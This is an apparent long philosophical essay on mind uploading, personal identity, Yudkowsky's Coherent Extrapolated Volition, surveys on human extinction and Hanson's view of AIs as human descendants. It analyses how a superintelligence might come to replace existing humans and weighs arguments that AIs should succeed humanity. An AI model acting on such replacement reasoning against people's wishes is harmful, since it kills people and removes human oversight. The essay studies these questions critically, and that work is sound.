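Suppose two computers run Nora in perfect step, with the same inputs, and a technician switches one off. The pattern continues without a gap, so a strict pattern theorist should say that nobody has died. The slogan about two originals doesn't settle whether anybody has died, because it might mean that there are two people, neither of them disposable, or that there is one person in two places.

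The case changes as soon as the copies learn different things. If one reads that the computer on the left will shut down at noon, and sees that she is running on it, she has something to worry about that the other doesn't. On Parfit's view she loses very little by being shut down, because somebody with all but a few hours of her memories will carry on with her plans. If the copies have spent twenty years apart, with different friends and different work, deleting one destroys a great deal that exists nowhere else.

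Yudkowsky once wrote that the risks of self-modification include "being murdered or suspended to disk" while an earlier backup takes over. A reader objected that if the backup was recent, this was more like wasting a day and forgetting it. The reader's description seems better when the backup is a day old, but not when it is twenty years old, and the pattern view offers no natural point at which Yudkowsky's description becomes the better one.

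The pattern view protects Nora well against the loss of what is in her mind, but it protects any particular running copy only weakly. To object to deleting a copy that is still identical to another, we have to believe that each stream of experience counts separately. That belief is hard to combine with Yudkowsky's complaint about hedonium. If the thousandth repetition of a perfect afternoon adds almost nothing, he has to explain why a second, identical Nora would add a lot.

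### Swapping Nora for a better version

Now suppose an engineer edits the scan before running it. The new mind keeps 95% of Nora's traits but is kinder, quicker and less anxious than she was. Is it an improved Nora, or a different person who has replaced her?

Similarity can't be enough to make the upload Nora, because a stranger who happened to share 95% of her traits would still be a stranger. A causal link isn't enough either. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) imagines an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, gradually turning into the composer Joseph Haydn. Even if Haydn had the better life by Bloggs's own standards, the change might be bad for Bloggs, because he would have to lose his memories, his goals and his whole personality, and would no longer be there to enjoy being Haydn.

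Yudkowsky reaches a similar conclusion in *Changing Emotions*. His example is a man who wants to become a female version of himself in brain as well as body. Yudkowsky thinks this would require rearranging billions of neurons, and that doing it in one step "just kills you and replaces you" with a newly imagined person. One reader, a transgender woman, objected that he was treating gendered behavior as hard-wired when much of it may be social. If she is right, the change is smaller than he supposed, but his point about identity would still apply to any change as large as the one he had in mind.

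He then considers how the man could survive. The new brain would have to recall the old memories in their original context, so it would need to keep the old circuits and switch between them and the new ones. No human has ever had a brain like that. Yudkowsky says we would have to leave the range of human designs to preserve the individual. The same could easily be true of Nora. If so, the people who most wanted to preserve her would have to stop insisting that she remain human.

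None of this shows whether a 5% edit is small enough. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know what experiment could test a claim about identity. Another reader thought there was nothing to test, and advised anyone who wanted to try a different kind of mind to decide that it would still be them. That advice is harmless for someone planning her own future, but dangerous as a rule for anyone with power over other people, who could replace them with improved versions and decide that everyone had survived.

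### Why small changes come first

Yudkowsky also has practical reasons for caution. In January 2009 he argued that human brains are badly suited to upgrading, because each part evolved to work with the other parts as they are. People with Williams syndrome, for example, have an unusually small rear cortex and normal frontal lobes. They tend to be talkative and extremely sociable, but many can't learn basic arithmetic, and as children they lack the normal fear of strangers. Following the neuroscientist Terrence Deacon, Yudkowsky suggests that signals from the frontal lobes dominate because the rest of the brain is too weak to balance them. If so, enlarging the frontal lobes of a healthy person might cause similar problems.

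Even if the first change works, it moves the brain further from the conditions evolution tested, so the sixth may be riskier than the first. Some kinds of madness might take a long time to appear. A person's goals might also shift too gradually for her to notice. Yudkowsky thinks that unassisted self-improvement would be a race against madness, but that a friendly superintelligence could manage the process by adjusting everything that depended on each change.

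Several readers thought he exaggerated. One noted that biological systems are generally robust, and others pointed out that some limits on brain size, such as the width of the birth canal, no longer apply. Hanson suggested that speeding up every part of the brain equally should be safe. That might well work for an upload like Nora, but it would give her more time to think without changing how she thinks.

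Yudkowsky worries most about changes to emotions, because emotions also determine what a person will want next. "Make the wrong shift, and you won't want to change back," he writes. He doesn't think we can keep exactly our present emotions forever, and he doubts that anyone hopes to still want chocolate-chip cookies when the last star burns out. But random changes would probably be bad, so there must be criteria for telling good changes from bad, and he ends the essay by asking what they are. The LessWrong wiki's *Fun Theory* partly answers this by saying that enhanced people could drop values they regret having, such as bloodlust, and keep the many they still endorse on reflection. This helps less than it seems to, because the mind doing the reflecting also changes.

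He is cautious about enhancement but does not oppose it. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) reports that he now suggests amplifying human intelligence as a way, perhaps the main way, to avoid extinction by AI, if the world can first delay building it. The hope is that much smarter people would solve the alignment problem. Under that plan, some people would accept risky changes to their own minds to keep everyone else alive.

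### A letter from a future self

Bostrom presents the change mainly as a benefit to the person who goes through it. In his *Letter from Utopia* (2007), a posthuman urges a present-day human to grow up by acquiring new capacities. According to Weir, the letter is signed "Your Possible Future Self", and its writer promises to be the reader's actual future if all goes well. This proposal differs greatly from replacing humans with a designed population, because the human is supposed to be there to enjoy the result.

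In his essay on becoming posthuman, Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity (for health, thought or emotion) far beyond what any human can reach without new technology. He describes someone who first gets a better memory and a cured knee and takes up the saxophone. At 170, this person invents art forms and speaks a language that can express thoughts no present human could have. Bostrom compares us to a tribe that has always lived in one narrow valley. We have seen very few of the possible ways to live, so it would be surprising if those few included all the best ones.

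He thinks that a person is most likely to survive the change if seven conditions hold:

- she gains capacities without losing old ones,
- the change is gradual,
- she freely and competently chooses each step,
- she can still use her old capacities from time to time,
- she keeps her memories and many of her basic desires,
- she keeps many of her relationships,
- and the change fits her life story and her idea of herself.

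Bostrom adds that a transformation could fall short of some of these and still be good for her, since we don't hold emigration or religious conversion to such a strict standard. His main comparison is with childhood. Adults remember nothing of being infants and share few of an infant's aims, yet nobody thinks growing up is bad for a child. He argues that if a theory of identity implies that becoming posthuman would destroy us, it probably implies that growing up does too, in which case that kind of destruction isn't bad for us.

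The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks that *any* great change is a kind of death. It is less convincing about Nora, because an infant has no long-term plans, settled convictions or marriage for the change to interrupt. Bostrom accepts part of this point, saying that becoming posthuman could be bad for Bloggs overall if he is deeply committed to his wife and she very much wants him to stay human.

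Weir's more general objection starts from Bostrom's letter, which appeals to our concern for our own survival. According to Parfit, that concern makes sense only if identity is a deep, all-or-nothing fact, perhaps one that requires a soul. But transhumanists usually defend uploading by saying that a person is just a pattern. If they are right, Weir argues, they lose their reason to want to be the ones who enjoy utopia. If they appeal to a deeper fact instead, they have no way to check that uploading preserves it, and even a superintelligence couldn't work it out from physical and psychological data. Hughes (2011), who is sympathetic to transhumanism, also complains in *Contradictions of the Enlightenment* that the movement has yet to face what the erosion of the self means for its plans.

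One could reply that people who learn what survival consists of should transfer their concern to that. Weir answers that someone who prized amethyst because she thought it magically prevented drunkenness could reasonably lose interest on learning that it was only violet quartz. But if survival is like amethyst, this applies to everyone. Even someone who stays in her own body will wake up tomorrow with only continuity with the person who fell asleep. So the dilemma gives Nora no special reason to prefer her biological life to the upload. As Weir points out, it does give her a reason to change slowly, because people who value continuity should want a lot of it.

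### Growth and replacement

Growth seems to differ from replacement in three ways. A person who grows consents to the change, is continuous with what comes after her, and is the one who benefits. All three hold at each step of Nora's thousand years, but it is much less clear that they hold for the change as a whole.

Suppose she replaces 3% of her current traits every decade. The share of the original Nora that remains after *n* decades is

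0.97ⁿ.

Every version of her is 97% the same as the version ten years earlier, so she is psychologically continuous throughout. But slightly less than half of her original mind is left after 230 years, about 5% after a thousand, and about 0.2% after two thousand. The mind at the end might be no more like her original mind than one an engineer designed from scratch.

Better memory could prevent some of this. Bostrom makes that reply to Walter Glannon, who thinks a person could not last 200 years because the psychological links to her earlier self would fail. If Nora replaces only 0.1% of her traits each decade, she still has about 90% of them after a thousand years. She could also keep everything and only add to it. But if the final mind is a thousand times as large as hers, she makes up only 0.1% of it. Every detail of her might survive in that mind and have almost no influence on what it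 does.

Consent weakens over the same period. The 70-year-old agreed to the scan and a few improvements, but her 500-year-old successor agreed to changes that the 70-year-old couldn't have understood and might have hated. Yudkowsky asks why a past self's wish to change back should bind the present self. It is just as unclear why a later self's approval should count as permission from the earlier one. Each step may benefit whoever takes it, but if the final mind isn't Nora, its wonderful life benefits somebody else.

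Gradual change differs from replacement because somebody lives through the years in between, not because it takes more calendar time. An upload that ran a million times faster than a brain could live through the whole thousand years in under nine hours. Nora could go to bed as herself, and the final mind would exist by breakfast, just as it would if an engineer had rewritten her overnight. But in the gradual case, there would be a thousand years of work, friendship and decisions, and at every point there would be a person with a strong interest in the near future who got the future she wanted. If the engineer rewrote her, Nora would never wake up to carry out her plans for the morning.

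This fits McMahan's view that a person's interest in her future depends partly on her psychological ties to it. Nora has strong ties to herself ten years from now and weak ties to the final mind. An overnight rewrite therefore deprives her of a great deal, while slow change never takes much from anyone at any one time. Growth and replacement differ morally in how they affect the people along the way. That difference gives no reason to prefer one final state to another, and anyone who wanted humans to exist at the end would be as disappointed by growth as by replacement.

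### People who want to stay human

Bioconservatives want the future to still include humans. Bostrom (2005), in *In defense of posthuman dignity*, counts Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama among them and describes their central claim as being that enhancement would undermine human dignity. He separates the fear that being posthuman might itself be degrading from the fear that posthumans might threaten ordinary people. He replies that dignity depends on what a being is and could become, not on where it came from, so posthumans could have it without depriving humans of theirs.

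That is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the later Nora would matter less than the earlier one. It doesn't address the bioconservative who admits she would matter just as much and still thinks a world without humans would have lost something. Bostrom comes closer to this worry when he considers the objection that a clover would gain nothing by growing into a rhododendron, because what is good for a thing depends on its kind. He answers that part of the objection is just the old concern about identity, since the clover would presumably cease to exist. Nora also differs from a clover in that she can look at another way of life and want it. For many people, wanting to learn and improve is part of the human way of life. Others want to have human children, grow old and die, and the complexity of value gives no reason to think they are mistaken.

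In the earlier example, a human needed an extra weight of 190, mostly because she used as many resources as ten designed lives. If Nora uploads and runs on 1 unit, her life, worth 10, takes the place of a single designed life worth 20, and the extra weight falls to 10. If she then improves until her life is worth 20, she needs no extra weight. Uploading could be the best answer existing humans have to the replacement argument, provided they survive the upload, but the position of those who refuse may get harder.

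But she has to keep up as designed lives become more efficient. If engineers learn to run them on a tenth of a unit each, her one unit could support ten, worth 200 in total, and she would need an extra weight of 180 unless she became more efficient too. The pressure to replace her has become pressure on her to change. It may make her change faster than she would choose to, which would violate Bostrom's condition that she choose each step freely. Her neighbor who stayed human now needs an extra weight of 1,990, and he can no longer argue that humans have no other way to survive.

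## A superintelligence that follows humanity's extrapolated wishes

Nora's neighbor would have less to fear from a superintelligence that did what people like him wanted. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) suggests that the first superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together." The proposal doesn't give the AI a list of values or a rule against replacing humans. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the neighbor's survival would depend on what he and everyone else would want under those conditions, and on how the AI combined their wishes.

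### Decisions and volitions

Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and has to pick one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his *volition*, because Fred would have asked for box B if he had known the facts. To find Fred's volition on harder questions, the AI would build a detailed model of his mind, perhaps from a complete readout of his brain. It would then estimate what he would want with more knowledge, more time to think and years of growing up alongside other people.

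The estimate also depends on who Fred would like to be. In another example, Fred plans to kill Steve. He says Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred, and he believes nobody should kill out of hatred. If he hated Steve less, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky leaves it out of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky distinguishes the "human", which is what we are, from the "humane", which is what we wish we were, and he wants the AI to capture both.

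Some extrapolated wishes are better guides than others. A wish has *spread* if the AI can't predict it. It has *muddle* if it contradicts itself, as when someone would resent getting a banana and would also resent not getting one. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as she is now. She would agree with a short-distance wish as soon as she heard the explanation, but would find her own long-distance wish incomprehensible.

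The AI would model everyone alive when it started and give no extra weight to its programmers, whom Yudkowsky calls "ordinary shmucks". Chimpanzees would be included only if humanity's extrapolated majority chose to include them. Infants are a hard case because a six-month-old's mind, extrapolated on its own, might not want to become an ordinary adult. This is one of Yudkowsky's reasons for having the AI look for a collective volition instead of giving each person what they would individually want.

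### How the AI would combine wishes

Yudkowsky says that strong, clear wishes count for more than weak, muddled ones in finding the collective volition, so 10% of humanity might outweigh 60%. He gives no formula, but a simple way to illustrate the idea is to multiply the strength of each person's wish by its clarity, from 0 (completely muddled) to 1 (completely clear), and add up the results for each side. Among 100 people, sixty whose wishes have a strength of 2 and a clarity of ¼ would have a total weight of 30, while ten whose wishes have a strength of 5 and a clarity of 1 would have a total weight of 50.

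Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier to block a plan than to push one through, especially when the wish behind the plan was distant. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. He thinks the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. We could build this into the formula by multiplying the weight of every objection by some number *k* greater than 1.

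Such a rule would greatly help existing humans, since replacing them would be a drastic plan and objecting to it would be easy. But Yudkowsky demoted the rule within days of writing it, because he had come to think that too many obstacles might prevent humanity from improving on the programmers' first attempt. CEV is only an *initial dynamic*. It first works out what procedure humanity would want, and can then replace itself with something completely different. He kept the rule as a possible feature of a good society, and would put it into the initial dynamic only if it didn't hinder such changes.

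### Why Yudkowsky leaves the values blank

Yudkowsky refuses to write a rule that protects existing people, even though that would be the obvious way to protect them and "Defend humans" is first on his list of motives.

His refusal follows partly from the complexity of value. A few great moral principles would leave out most of the hundreds of drives in human psychology, and he thinks humanity would suffer wherever the missing ones mattered. He also expects programmers to make moral mistakes they can't see. He points out that most Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by much of what Americans accepted in 2000. He thinks that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong.

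Yudkowsky also argues from fairness. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are brilliant enough to build a superintelligence and humble enough to fear their errors. He would not want them to program in the Qur'an, and they would not want him to program in his morality. Each side could advise the other to extrapolate everyone's wishes, so he follows that advice himself. When a reader, Christian Rovner, said he was uncomfortable that a majority might coerce a minority, Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn about inalienable rights only from the people who believe in them. If most of extrapolated humanity didn't believe in a right, he argued, adding it anyway would amount to taking over the world.

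### Whether the AI needs people after it has read their minds

CEV makes humans specifiers in the fullest sense, since everything the AI does is supposed to come from their minds. But humans don't have to stay alive to fill that role. If the AI scans everyone's brain at noon and a disaster kills everyone a minute later, the AI can still calculate the same volition from the scans.

The superintelligence would presumably find from the scans that nearly everyone had wanted to live. An AI that served their volition would have tried to prevent the disaster and might now try to run the scans as uploads. So with the scans, such an AI wouldn't need living people as a source of information, but the scans would also give it a reason to keep those people alive.

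Yudkowsky gives living people other roles too. In his mailing-list post *Re: Collective Volition* (2004), he corrected a reader who had described humanity's volition as data for the AI to use, saying that the AI defines itself as an approximation to that volition. An approximation can be wrong, and the people whose volition it approximates are a good check on it. Where humanity's course isn't predictable, the AI should also leave options open and wait for people to decide. Eventually they might know enough to run things by direct vote.

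These are good reasons to preserve humanity for a while. The need for a check fades as the AI's models improve. The need for a decision lasts longer, for two reasons. Yudkowsky wants the models to be nonsentient, which may limit their accuracy, and quantum randomness may mean there is no single answer to predict. But uploads, or people's descendants, could also make the remaining decisions. Neither role protects any one person. Yudkowsky suggests that the AI might be confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to some proposal. One death among eight billion people would hardly change that estimate.

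Yudkowsky's backup plans don't need existing people even to specify what the AI should value. If CEV turned out badly, he would consider extrapolating the wishes of an idealized generic human, or of an imaginary civilization of genetically diverse and exceptionally nice people. That civilization might hold all the values he hopes to find in the real one, but its members would have no real children or friends whom they wanted to keep alive.

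### Wishes about particular people

The best reason to expect CEV to protect existing humans is that most of them want to live and want their families and friends to live. Fred's request for box A changes when he learns more because it depended on a false belief. A father's wish for his daughter to live doesn't depend on believing that she is the best possible use of her atoms. Learning that a designed child would be happier and need less food wouldn't show him that his wish was based on a mistake.

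These wishes also have the properties that make a wish count in CEV. They are usually strong and clear, and it takes little extrapolation to get to them from what people want now. They are also compatible with each other. Yudkowsky observes that the hatreds of Israelis and Palestinians work against each other, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other. Most people don't love everyone, but if each person wants ten particular others to live, then each person has on average ten others who want her to live, and in a rich enough world the AI can satisfy all these wishes together. People whom nobody loves would have to rely on their own wish to live and on the general goodwill of others.

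Granting the wishes may also require very little sacrifice, as in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise between humans and super-beneficiaries. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine giving the Milky Way to a majority that wants a fairly ordinary utopia, and the other reachable galaxies to a minority that wants to maximize total well-being. Even people who had lost their attachment to existing humans might have little reason to oppose this division.

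### How reflection could weaken these wishes

People might become less partial if they learned where partiality comes from. Animals that favored their own young left more descendants, so natural selection would have produced love of one's own children whether or not it was morally justified. Evolutionary debunking arguments conclude from such an origin that we should trust the attitude less. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* connects these arguments to the choice of values for AI and recommends a parliamentary approach, in which rival moral theories have delegates in proportion to how plausible they are. Debunking might reduce the number of delegates who favor partiality without removing them all.

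If debunking undermines partiality, it undermines impartial concern too. Evolution also explains why we feel sympathy and dislike pain, so anyone who gave up every evolved attitude would have no basis for impartial concern either. And the fact that an attitude's origin has nothing to do with moral truth is a problem only if there is a moral truth for the attitude to miss. Yudkowsky thinks the standard is in human brains, and he says in the 2004 paper that a physical explanation of why we care about something does not devalue it, so a father who agrees can learn why he loves his daughter and go on loving her.

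But CEV depends on what people *would* come to want, even if their reasons would be bad. Some people already wish they were less partial, so the step that removes hatred from Fred's volition could also remove their favoritism by following their own ideal.

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a milder version of this conflict. You are buying your partner a birthday present, and you suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection you could no longer justify giving your partner's interests any special importance. They doubt you would put the present back, and suspect most people would either ignore the judgment of their idealized selves or see those selves as undesirably alien. CEV can accommodate this reaction, because Yudkowsky says the AI should extrapolate people only in ways they would want. It should therefore check whether you want to lose your partiality before it extrapolates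 a version of you without it. This protects people who endorse their attachments, but not people who feel guilty about them.

Someone who became fully impartial would still care about existing humans, but she would care about designed beings equally, so the extra weight that each human needed in the earlier example, 190, would have to come from somewhere else. According to AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion*, a large fraction of AI developers are utilitarians or lean utilitarian, and their "species impartiality" could ultimately imply that AIs should replace humans. CEV would protect humans well against a small group that wants to impose this conclusion, because its members would get no more influence than anybody else. But it wouldn't protect them if the rest of humanity would reach the same conclusion on reflection.

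### Would people agree after reflection?

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same spot and each go ten meters in any direction are still close together, but if they keep walking for 100 miles, a slight difference in direction takes them far apart. So people today may seem to agree mainly because they have reflected so little. In one version of this model, each person's view wanders randomly over a plane. The expected distance between two people then grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection leaves them ten times as far apart.

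Good arguments might lead everyone toward the same views, which would make real reflection unlike a random walk. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow for this, but they don't expect it to be enough to produce agreement. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. If there is no objective standard, nothing forces them to set these "free parameters" the same way. Even if there is one, it may be so strange that people refuse to act on it.

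Forethought's *Better Futures*, the collection that includes their essay, distinguishes three possibilities: almost nobody converges, humans converge with each other but not with aliens and AIs, or all three groups broadly converge. It argues that the second is less likely than the other two. But humans as a group are a special source of values only if the second is true. If almost nobody converges, humanity has no shared view of the good for an AI to follow. If all three groups converge, an AI could get much the same view by extrapolating aliens' wishes.

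Still, keeping existing people alive takes far less agreement than Moorhouse and MacAskill are looking for. They ask whether people would agree closely enough to achieve most of the value that the future could have, which they consider a very narrow target. People who disagreed about every detail of the ideal galaxy could agree that nobody should kill them. Yudkowsky guesses that humanity would want only this sort of help from CEV, "emergency first aid" that leaves people to work out their own future. If people agreed on nothing at all, the AI should shut itself down safely, and humans would be as exposed as before to old age and to other people's AIs.

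Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, thinks nobody knows the right way to reflect on values, and that finding out would take at least a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how to do philosophy. The solution would also have to convince everyone. Until then, somebody has to choose a method, and the choice could decide whether humans survive. People who studied abstract arguments alone might become more impartial than people who reflected among their families. Yudkowsky rules out extrapolating the person you would become "alone in a padded cell", but he admits that different reasonable starting points may lead to different stable results.

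Dai also thinks that morality is in large part a status game. If he is right, the people we wish we were may partly be people others would admire. Extrapolation would then push toward impartial values in a society that admires impartiality, and toward partial ones in a society that admires family loyalty. Either result would reflect what the society admires, and would be weak evidence about whether humans were worth keeping.

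Reflection may not make everyone kinder, either. *David Althaus's Shortform* argues that malevolence and ideological fanaticism might survive even long reflection, and that some fanatics with access to powerful AI would use it to make reality fit their beliefs. A fanatic may care deeply about some existing humans and still want others dead.

### What people say about extinction now

Surveys can at least show where reflection would start. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said it would. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked about extinction within the next 100 years. They found that 69% and 66% of two American samples (185 and 251 people) and 70% of a Chinese sample (143 people) called it bad.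 Between 7% and 9% of each sample called it good, and the rest said it was neither.

Schubert and colleagues also tested why people think extinction is bad. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, and those who did then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The first difference involves four times as many deaths, so people who care mainly about the victims should choose it, while those who care mainly about humanity's future should choose the second, because people could recover from losing 80% of the population. Other groups considered altered versions of the question. The table gives the share of each group who thought the second difference was greater, and so found extinction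 uniquely bad.

| Version of the question | 1,251 Britons | 855 Americans | 196 Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans die | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead | 44% | 35% | not tested |
| People become unable to have children | 47% | 29% | not tested |
| Humans die, with a reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | not tested |
| Humans die, but survival would lead to a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

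Without a prompt, most people seem to care more about the people who would die than about the survival of the species, which is more encouraging for existing humans than for humanity as a whole. Childlessness is the closest of these cases to Shiller's peaceful extinction because nobody dies early, and more than 80% of participants in both countries still ranked universal childlessness as the worst outcome. But involuntary childlessness harms people who want children, whereas Shiller imagines people being content with artificial heirs.

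The replacement argument also depends on people thinking that creating happy beings makes the world better. Schubert and colleagues asked people whether adding a happy person improves the world, and the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, barely above the midpoint. Coleman and colleagues found that people thought a painful extinction was worse than a painless one, but tended to think extinction was bad even without suffering. One of the main reasons participants gave was the loss of all human progress. Successors who remembered and continued human achievements might prevent much of that loss.

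*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) presents a nationally representative US survey with 3,500 responses from 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 69% of respondents supported a ban on sentient AI, but 38% supported legal rights for it. So most people opposed creating beings who might replace them, though a large minority would have given those beings rights if they were created.

All this is weak evidence about extrapolated wishes. None of the questions above offered a choice between humans and flourishing successors. Most of Coleman and colleagues' participants pictured a catastrophe that killed everyone and caused great suffering, not a gentle replacement. People's answers also change easily. A few sentences about a utopia more than tripled the share of Britons who found extinction uniquely bad, and CEV would add much more than that.

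The answers may be muddled too, in Yudkowsky's sense. Of the 185 Americans in Coleman and colleagues' first sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. When the sample of 251 ranked eight issues, they put extinction risk sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. A survey also counts everyone equally, while CEV would take account of how strong and clear people's wishes are.

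We have a little evidence about how thinking harder affects these views. Schubert and colleagues gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In both countries, people who did better were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This could mean that reflection shifts attention from present victims to the long-term future, which would help the species more than it helped particular people. But doing well on puzzles doesn't show that someone has reflected on ethics. Coleman and colleagues gave people 10 to 15 minutes of training in how to weigh a disaster's probability against its size. The training did not change how highly people prioritized preventing extinction. Yudkowsky has years of growth in mind, though, so reflection might still change their views a great deal.

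### A wish, a right and a veto

We can't predict what humanity would want, so it matters how much protection existing people would have if most of humanity came to favor replacing them. Suppose the only humans are Ruth, Sam and Tom. After extrapolation, Ruth and Sam favor a plan in which all three die painlessly and designed beings take over their resources, but Tom wants to live.

If Tom has only a *wish* to survive, the AI weighs it against the other wishes. Suppose everyone's wishes are perfectly clear, Tom objects with a strength of 10, and Ruth and Sam each support the plan with a strength of 4. Tom wins, 10 to 8. If further reflection raises their support to 6 each, he loses, 12 to 10. Counting objections double would save him, 20 to 12, but four supporters with a strength of 6 would still outweigh him, 24 to 20. A large enough majority gets its way whatever fixed multiplier is used.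 Yudkowsky concedes that CEV has this weakness, writing that if 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%.

A *right* to survive limits what the AI may do, whatever the total. If the AI may never kill an existing person who wants to live, Tom is safe however many people disagree with him. Ruth and Sam can still choose to die and leave their resources to the designed beings. The right would also have to guarantee Tom enough to live on, because otherwise the AI could let him starve without technically killing him. The right would not guarantee him human company, and he could end up the last human.

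A *veto* for each person stops the AI from doing anything that somebody rejects. Tom could block the whole plan, including the parts that affect only Ruth and Sam. But Ruth could also block the medicine that would save Tom from dying of old age, so a veto protects him from the AI but not from the dangers he already faces. It would also reward extortion. Yudkowsky mentions a man called Dennis who thinks he ought to own the world, and with a veto, Dennis could reject everything else until he got it. Even without anyone like Dennis, a veto would probably paralyze a large population. If each of eight billion people had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of rejecting a proposal, the chance that nobody rejected it would be

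(1 − 10⁻⁹)^(8 × 10⁹) ≈ e⁻⁸,

or about 0.03%.

Rights and vetoes also work differently depending on whether they follow Tom's current wishes or his extrapolated ones. Suppose Tom would come to favor replacement after a thousand years of reflection, but he has heard the argument and still says no today. A right that depends on his extrapolated wishes would let the AI kill him over his protests, so his protection isn't worth much unless it depends on what he wants now. Yudkowsky thinks an objection like Tom's settles the matter when one human is helping another, because people are too easily tempted to interfere with others "for their own good". He says different precautions apply to an AI.

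A right of this kind seems the best of the three, and Yudkowsky's own reasoning supports including one in the initial dynamic. He prefers a collective procedure to an individual one because humanity could later switch from collective to individual but not back. He also says that an initial dynamic shouldn't begin with steps that nobody can reverse, and killing everyone who exists is such a step. A temporary rule against killing people who want to live also seems to pass his test with the al-Qaeda programmers, since he would certainly want them to adopt it and they would want him to do the same. He worries that he would get some rights wrong, which is a good reason to keep the list short but a weaker reason to include no rights at all.

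Even this rule would be hard to define, because an animalist would say that uploading someone by destroying his brain kills him, and Yudkowsky would disagree. The disagreement matters to Nora's neighbor because Yudkowsky includes "everyone will be uploaded whether they like it or not" among the shocking things that might happen in a good future.

Yudkowsky relies instead on a possible Last Judge, a person who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted and could only approve or reject it. The Judge could save Tom by rejecting it. But the programmers would choose someone tolerant and broad-minded, since any really good future is bound to contain something that horrifies us. A Judge tolerant enough to accept a strange but wonderful future might also accept one without Tom.

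Yudkowsky guesses that whatever procedure humanity chose to replace CEV would include a bill of rights. That bill might bind every later system that people voted for, "even if we change our minds later."

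## Distant human descendants compared with AI whose values diverge

People who write a bill of rights to bind later generations expect some of those generations to disagree with them, and given enough time, some almost certainly will. The values of a lineage or society change for many reasons, and this *value drift* would continue even if nobody ever built an AI.

In one possible future a thousand years from now, our biological descendants run the world, and their values would shock us. In another, AIs run the world, and their values would shock us just as much. Given 1,000 choices between possible worlds, the descendants and the AIs would each choose differently from us in 300. In both futures, everyone alive today lives out a long life in peace. Many people would still accept the human future and dread the AI one, and it is not obvious what could justify the difference.

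People who compare distant human descendants with AIs may be imagining descendants with odd views about marriage and property, and AIs that see no point in anyone being conscious. If value is fragile, a single disagreement about consciousness could matter more than 299 about marriage. A fair comparison therefore requires disagreements that are equally serious as well as equally numerous.

### Fear of AI as fear of the future

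Hanson thinks that, in a fair comparison, very little justifies treating the two cases differently. *Most AI Fear Is Future Fear* (2023) assumes that human cultures are very plastic, that over the last 100,000 years they have changed at rates that roughly track technological and economic change, and that those rates will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If so, our descendants will soon have very different values from ours, whatever happens with AI.

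Hanson considers a world that changes as much in a decade as ours would in a thousand years at current rates. Someone who lived there for 80 years would see 8,000 years' worth of change. People alive today might therefore live to see the distant human future and object to it.

He then compares this with the fear that a single AI will suddenly improve itself and take over, and finds three differences. People would make these descendants out of metal and math instead of by sex and parenting, the change would be faster, and one AI would be less likely than a whole world to preserve the property rights of obsolete humans. One reader replied that he hadn't highlighted another difference, that all humans die. That is the best reason to fear AI, but it isn't about the values of the distant future, and neither of the two futures here includes it.

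Hanson has made the same charge in many other places. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he attributes the fear partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to a fear of change that ignorance makes worse. In *AI is Acceleration*, he adds that descendants have always changed their values against their ancestors' wishes and eventually won most conflicts with them, and that stopping AIs from doing the same would take unprecedented powers over descendants. He was still writing about it in September 2026, in the post *Don't Other AIs*.

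Hanson may well be right about why people are afraid. But if a future of distant human descendants and a future of AI with divergent values are equally strange, we could consistently fear both, so he needs a reason to accept both instead.

### Whether AIs are descendants

One reason he gives is that AIs are literally our descendants. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he defines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of her code for her own and her descendants' behavior. He says that for at least ten thousand years, most human genes in this sense have been in culture rather than DNA. People are now giving AIs tendencies to express and value laughter, love, music, law and liberty, which those AIs will tend to pass on to the AIs they help build. He compares hostility to AI with a ban on leaving Earth, on the grounds that people in space might one day outnumber everyone here.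 He thinks that before anyone lives in space, there is no rival group to be hostile to, only descendants who would live somewhere else.

Hanson also argues that natural selection favors instincts to support one's descendants, even very different ones. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) argues that he misses a basic distinction. Whatever we count as a gene, the argument has another problem. Natural selection determines which traits spread, but that gives nobody a reason to want them to spread. Someone who adopts a child instead of having a biological child, for example, isn't making a mistake.

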